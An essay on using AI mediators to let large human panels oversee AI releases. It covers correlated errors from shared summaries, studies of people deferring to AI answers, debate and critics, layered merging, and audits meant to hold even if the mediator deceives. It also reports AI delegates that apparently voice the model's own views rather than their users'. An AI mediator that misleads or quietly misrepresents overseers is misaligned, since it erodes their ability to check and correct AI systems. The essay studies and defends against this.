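This defence makes a lone objector's warning less prominent. Suppose 120 overseers favour release, and 80 of them endorse the argument that the system is safe. One overseer posts a warning that rebuts the argument, and nobody else endorses the warning. With a link weight of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the warning scores 1 + 40 = 41, which could put it near the top of the list. The defence reduces the link weight to 1/120 and the score to about 1.3. The panel has to choose between protection against floods and prominence for a single warning, but it can see this trade-off in the formula.

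Syed and colleagues argue that an opaque mediator is unsuitable for a binding process however well it performs, just as an accurate vote count would be if nobody could audit it. Their case is strong when the mediator chooses which arguments to show, because a simple rule does that reasonably well. It is weaker when the mediator drafts or summarises, because a simple rule can't process the meaning of text and members can still reject the result.

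Even if the rule is published, the operator decides which endorsements enter the database and could quietly stop returning some people's arguments. Syed and colleagues therefore want participants to keep their own copies of the records and run the rule on their own computers.

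## What AI mediation can add to scalable oversight

A panel doesn't need a language model to choose which arguments its members see. But a thousand overseers who want to know what everyone wrote would struggle without one. The case for using AI mediators in scalable oversight runs as follows:

1. Groups can judge better than individuals.
2. What mainly stops large groups from overseeing AI is their members' limited attention.
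3. An AI mediator makes that attention go further.
4. So groups with AI mediators can oversee more than groups without them.

Each premise is partly true, but the mediator is itself an AI that the group can't fully check, and it can make members' mistakes more alike.

### How much better a group can judge

Condorcet gave the classic proof that groups judge better in 1785. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, every member is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. Five judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 84%:

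$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right.

The weak assumption is that votes are independent, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never influence each other may still share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Anything that affects several votes tends to make people right or wrong together, and a summary that every member reads is a strong influence of this kind.

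Suppose the summary is misleading in one case in ten and cuts each judge's accuracy to 30% in those cases. The majority of five judges is then right only 16% of the time, compared with 84% in the other cases. The majority's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or about 77%.

| Judges | Independent judges | One shared summary, misleading in 1 case in 10 | A separate summary each, misleading independently |
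|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 78% |
| 11 | 92% | 84% | 87% |
| 25 | 98% | 89% | 95% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 100% |

When panel members share a summary, the panel's accuracy can't exceed 90%, however large it is. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved more generally that as a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading. Adding members still helps up to that limit. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) likewise conclude that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

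The shared summary also makes a unanimous verdict less reliable. It would be right 89% of the time, compared with 99% if the five judges were independent. A panel that wants to be 95% sure before it releases an AI system could not reach that confidence by voting.

The ceiling exists only because the misleading summary pushes judges' accuracy below 50%, as *Odds Law* (2026) shows for shared errors in general. If the summary cut their accuracy to 55%, a large enough panel would still get the right answer. A mediator that slightly lowers every judge's accuracy therefore does less damage to a large group than one that is usually excellent but occasionally leads most judges to the wrong answer.

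The summary in this example only does harm, but a real one should also improve members' judgment in the nine cases where it isn't misleading. For five judges, an increase from 70% to about 77% in those cases would make up for the loss. For 25 judges no increase would be enough, because even perfect judgment in those cases would leave them at about 90%, below the 98% they could reach on their own. But this assumes they could judge the material unaided. If nobody has time to read it, their unaided accuracy may be close to 50%, and even 77% would be a big improvement.

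The table's last column suggests giving each member a summary from a different model. For five judges this makes almost no difference, but for a large panel it removes the ceiling if the models' errors are independent. Unfortunately they aren't. When the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\gamma$, their votes are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are worth about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth 3.5, and differences in model family, prompt style or training did not explain away their shared errors. Those models were grading answers and texts, not mediating, but nothing suggests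 that their summaries would be more independent.

### Does AI help people catch its mistakes?

Human attention is scarce, as most Community Notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. But more attention helps only if people can use it to find errors, and the best evidence on whether they can is discouraging.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them typical of oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Three people answered each question separately, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Without help, the committees were right 62.5% of the time. Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right 65.3% of the time, but it and the committees were often right on different questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored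 78.0%.

The team then had AI models help the raters. Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, or Google's Gemini split the question into parts and answered those it was confident about.

| | No help | Sonnet's candidates | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| On questions Sonnet alone got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| On questions Gemini alone got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
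| On detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

The overall figures barely changed, but committees became more accurate where the model was right and much less accurate where it was wrong, so they lost many of the corrections that made them useful. This is the shared error from the jury calculation, this time measured in real people. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, and the committee members never discussed anything with each other. On two of the eight datasets, the helpers couldn't search the web, while the models they were compared with could.

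More time doesn't solve the problem either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to look into. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. They would have scored 75% by always accepting GPT-4's answer.

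After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Another possible explanation is that an honest search on a hard question can turn up misleading evidence, and participants did move less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. A group that did its research before seeing GPT-4's answers would help to separate these explanations. The closest comparison was a group of ten people who had no AI help. They also averaged 73%, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but a panel might want to test what its best members find when they research a question before seeing the mediator's answer.

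Models better than GPT-4 (2023) make fewer errors, which makes people who defer to them more accurate but also makes the remaining errors harder to spot. In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters improved with practice until AI help no longer benefited them, so a panel may sometimes gain more from training its members than from giving them AI help.

As a simple precaution, panel members can record a judgment before they see the mediator's output, and the panel can count those early votes separately. This doesn't prevent deference, since Recchia's participants also gave an initial answer and still deferred. But it preserves votes that the mediator hasn't influenced, and the panel can look more closely at cases where the early and late votes differ widely.

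### Who checks the mediator?

The members of a group can't read and weigh a thousand opinions themselves, so they have to take an AI's summary partly on trust. But scalable oversight exists because people can't simply trust AI with work they can't check. The argument for AI mediation therefore assumes a solution to a smaller version of the same problem. Adding a second AI to check the first doesn't solve this, because someone has to check the second one too.

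Using an AI mediator to oversee AI is most circular when the mediator is closely related to the system under review. A model that misses a danger in its own behaviour probably won't detect when a summary leaves out a warning about it. Even models from different companies tend to make similar errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, against 0.41 between the people and a model. People are worth keeping in the process because they make different errors from models, and they lose that advantage if the mediator leads them to make the same ones.

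Still, the regress can end, because checking is often easier than doing. Summarising a thousand opinions would take a person a long time, but anyone can quickly check whether a sentence quoted in the summary appears in the original opinion. A mediator helps oversight if it replaces a task too large for anyone to check with smaller ones that people can check.

### Critics and debaters

Tessler and colleagues suggest training an AI to criticise the mediator's output, and cite a 2022 experiment in which AI critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. A critic's claim is often easy to verify. For example, if the critic reports that opinion 412 describes a dosing error that the summary omits, a member can confirm this in a minute. But a critic can also invent flaws, or miss real ones that the mediator also missed.

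In debate, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions in front of a judge, on the theory that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Li and colleagues propose using debate for Community Notes. One AI would check a note's sources for misrepresentation and search for counter-evidence, another would defend the note, and the rater would decide between them. They haven't tested this, and raters who have too little time to evaluate a short note would also have to read a debate about it.

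A small test by Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. They measured how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{advantage of truth} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability it gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that one. If an honest AI gets 0.8 and a lying one gets 0.6, the advantage is 0.29. (The experiments used a similar measure that avoids infinite values.) Debate gave truth the largest advantage, while consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone. A lone mediator that answers questions about its own summary closely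 resembles a consultant, so it may have the same weakness. But the judge was a small language model and the questions were school mathematics, so the results may not carry over to human overseers.

With human judges the benefit is less clear. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about four questions each, three of which it had answered correctly beforehand. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This group scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model, and the overall benefit of the arguments wasn't statistically significant. But those who read the arguments were right more often than the others when the model was wrong, according to an exploratory analysis. These are the cases in which a human overseer matters. A panel could ask its mediator for the best case on each side before asking it for a conclusion.

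### A thousand people at a hundred tables

Another remedy is to break up the mediator's task. Tessler and colleagues propose merging 1,000 opinions in layers. The mediator would merge ten opinions at each of 100 tables, then combine the results from ten tables in each cluster, and finally combine the results from the ten clusters. They cite a 2021 project in which GPT-3 summarised whole books this way, but nobody has tried the plan with a thousand people.

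Dividing members into tables greatly reduces the time needed for checking. If each opinion has 100 words, a member can read every opinion from their own table in about four minutes. That adds up to about 70 hours for the whole group, compared with 7,000 if everyone read every opinion. Only 11 merges take place above the table level, so a few people could check them all.

Mistakes affect more people in later merges. A mistake at one table affects ten people, and nine neighbouring tables may outweigh it, but a mistake in the final merge affects all 1,000. Losses also build up. If each of three merges has a 90% chance of keeping a certain point, the point reaches the final statement 73% of the time. If the same model does every merge and leans towards release by 0.03 each time, the total lean could reach 0.09, because the layers share the same bias.

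Even perfectly accurate merges can distort the result. Suppose each merge keeps only the majority's position. Six of the ten people at a table can then decide its text, six of the ten tables in a cluster can decide the cluster's text, and six of the ten clusters can decide the final statement, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000 could win. Random seating makes such an extreme result very unlikely, but it can also eliminate objections that a minority shares. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 members share an objection, and each merge keeps only points that appear in at least three of its ten texts. With random seating, only about one of the 100 tables would have three such members, so the objection would almost certainly be gone after the second merge. But it would reach the final statement if 27 of the 50 sat in threes at nine tables, with three of those tables in each of three clusters. Whoever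 assigns the seats therefore has some power over which views reach the final statement.

Tessler and colleagues' mediator looks for common ground, so it might treat minorities better than majority rule does. A panel could also let any table attach an objection that goes to the top level without being merged.

### Specialists who can only say no

A panel can also divide a question by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the observation that a specialist who can't solve a hard problem can often rule out an answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

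Such answers are enough to estimate how accurate an AI is, even if nobody knows the right answers. For questions with $K$ options, the procedure picks one option at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. Where the specialist says no, the evaluator checks whether the AI avoided that option. If it did so in a share $q$ of cases, its estimated accuracy is

$$A = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

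With four options, an AI that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The formula corrects for luck, because a wrong answer still avoids the excluded option two times out of three. In this example, the evaluator needs nearly four times as many exclusions as full answers to get the same precision.

In tests on several benchmarks, the estimates were usually close to the true accuracy, though noisy when there were many options and few questions. But Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' verdicts from the benchmarks' answer keys, so the specialists never made mistakes. The method also measures average accuracy, which doesn't settle any single case, and it needs a fixed list of options, each with an expert. There is no such list for the dangers of a new AI system, and a danger that falls between cybersecurity and medicine may go unnoticed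 because each specialist correctly says that it isn't in their field.

### Checks that need no trust in the model

The strongest way out of the circle is a check that works even if the mediator is trying to deceive the group. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI that claims its conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. The organiser then draws one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw has a known chance of finding it, whatever the AI says. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed to make an undetected conflict unlikely.

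In an audit by random sample, the number of checks needed depends on how widespread the errors are. If only one of 20 requirements fails, checking all 20 is quicker than sampling at random. But if a bad summary misquotes at least a tenth of the members it cites, 29 random checks keep the risk of accepting it below 5%, whether it cites 100 people or 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error, which makes an honest summary more likely to fail a longer review. If a person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, an honest summary has at least about a 75% chance of passing all 29. The group then has to decide whether a failed check means rejection or a second look.

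This approach works for claims with a definite answer, such as "Every quotation matches what a member wrote", but not for "This summary is balanced", which nobody can break down into a complete list of requirements. There has been no human trial yet. Zhang and colleagues also describe an older experiment that split arguments into steps and showed each judge only one. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied so much that the combined result was unreliable.

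### Delegates that deliberate for their owners

Most of these remedies still require people to participate themselves. *Habermolt*, the paper on AI representatives, describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that takes part in discussions on their behalf. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes an opinion in each. Agents can also write candidate statements for the whole group. Every agent ranks the candidates, and the Schulze method picks the winner. When someone adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents update them. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at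 any time, and a weekly email shows them the agent's recent action that an AI considers most likely to misrepresent them.

Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing users about the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. But the pattern suggests that the agents were partly expressing the model's usual view of the subject instead of their users' views. If so, a panel of a hundred such agents would be only as reliable as a small panel.

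The researchers also compared the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods. Two AI judges rated the site's statements as the most representative, but gave them only 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single prompt asking a model to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9. One judge rated these statements far less representative than the site's, while the other rated them only slightly less representative.

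The most important finding for oversight is that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted. The other 83 may have been content, and little depended on the outcome. But humans control this system by correcting their agents, and few did. Corrections also have a limited effect, because changing an agent's memory affects only its future opinions.

Human oversight becomes nominal when people can no longer change the result in practice, because they don't know their delegate took part, find out only after the decision takes effect, or make a correction that isn't applied to the decision it concerns. This is tolerable for a website that can recount its votes at any time, but a panel that releases an AI model often can't undo the release. The panel's delegates could reasonably gather information and draft opinions, but each member should confirm their own vote before it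 counts, and silence should not count as approval.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect. Whether a hospital's AI assistant leaks patient records is a question of fact. All the overseers can be wrong about it, and a fair vote won't stop the leak. How much privacy patients should give up for faster treatment is a question of value. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers, but a panel has no known answers to check its judgments against, so it should aim to represent the people affected fairly.

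Questions of fact and questions of value need different mediators. On questions of fact, the mediator should keep people's judgments independent, find those with relevant knowledge and give more weight to better evidence. On questions of value, it should give security experts no extra weight, and it should report how views are distributed without pushing people toward agreement. The reasons for involving people also differ. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that if AI alone consistently beats people working with AI, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions. AI may reach that point on many questions of fact. The argument doesn't extend to questions of value, because patients have a claim to a say over the risks they face even if they can't outperform a model.

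The question "Is this system safe enough?" involves both facts and values, and how a mediator separates them can determine the answer. A panel might, for example, release a system only if it causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses and if that risk is acceptable.

| | Is the risk below 1 in 10,000? (fact) | Is that risk acceptable? (value) | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
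| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A mediator that combines the answers to the two questions will report that the panel considers the risk low and acceptable, which implies release, while one that combines the members' conclusions will report that the panel opposes release by two votes to one. Both reports are accurate, so the panel has to choose the procedure before anyone votes. Separating the questions also shows whether the members disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to take.

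### When one warning should be enough

Majority voting works when every member has some evidence about the question, but it fails in a search for rare dangers because the one person who has seen the danger is outvoted. If 200 reviewers each try a medical assistant once and it makes a deadly error in one use out of 200, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees the error and practically no chance that most of them do. Agreement among the other 199 is then the wrong goal. A single counterexample disproves a claim that a system never does something, which is also why Zhang and colleagues reject a claim after one failed check.

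A simple veto would go too far, though. If each of the 200 reviewers had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm in 87% of reviews, and almost no system would ever pass. One warning should therefore be enough to pause a release while someone investigates, but not to end it. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on the stakes:

$$\text{pause if} \quad p \times \text{harm} > \text{cost of delay}$$

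Here $p$ is the probability that the warning is real and that the pause would prevent the harm. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, a warning justifies a pause even if $p$ is only 2%. The same probability would not justify a pause over clumsy phrasing in the assistant's answers. The rule suits harms that are severe, hard to reverse and possible to investigate quickly. The threshold has to be higher when delay is itself dangerous, for instance because patients are waiting for a treatment.

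A member who opposes a release for other reasons could abuse the rule by repeatedly raising warnings. The panel can limit this by requiring each warning to describe something others can test, such as the prompt that produced the wrong dose, and by setting a deadline for the investigation. An AI mediator could help by grouping duplicate warnings and finding the records needed to test them. But it should not be able to close a warning or judge it not serious, because a mistaken dismissal would exclude the last person in the process who had seen the danger.
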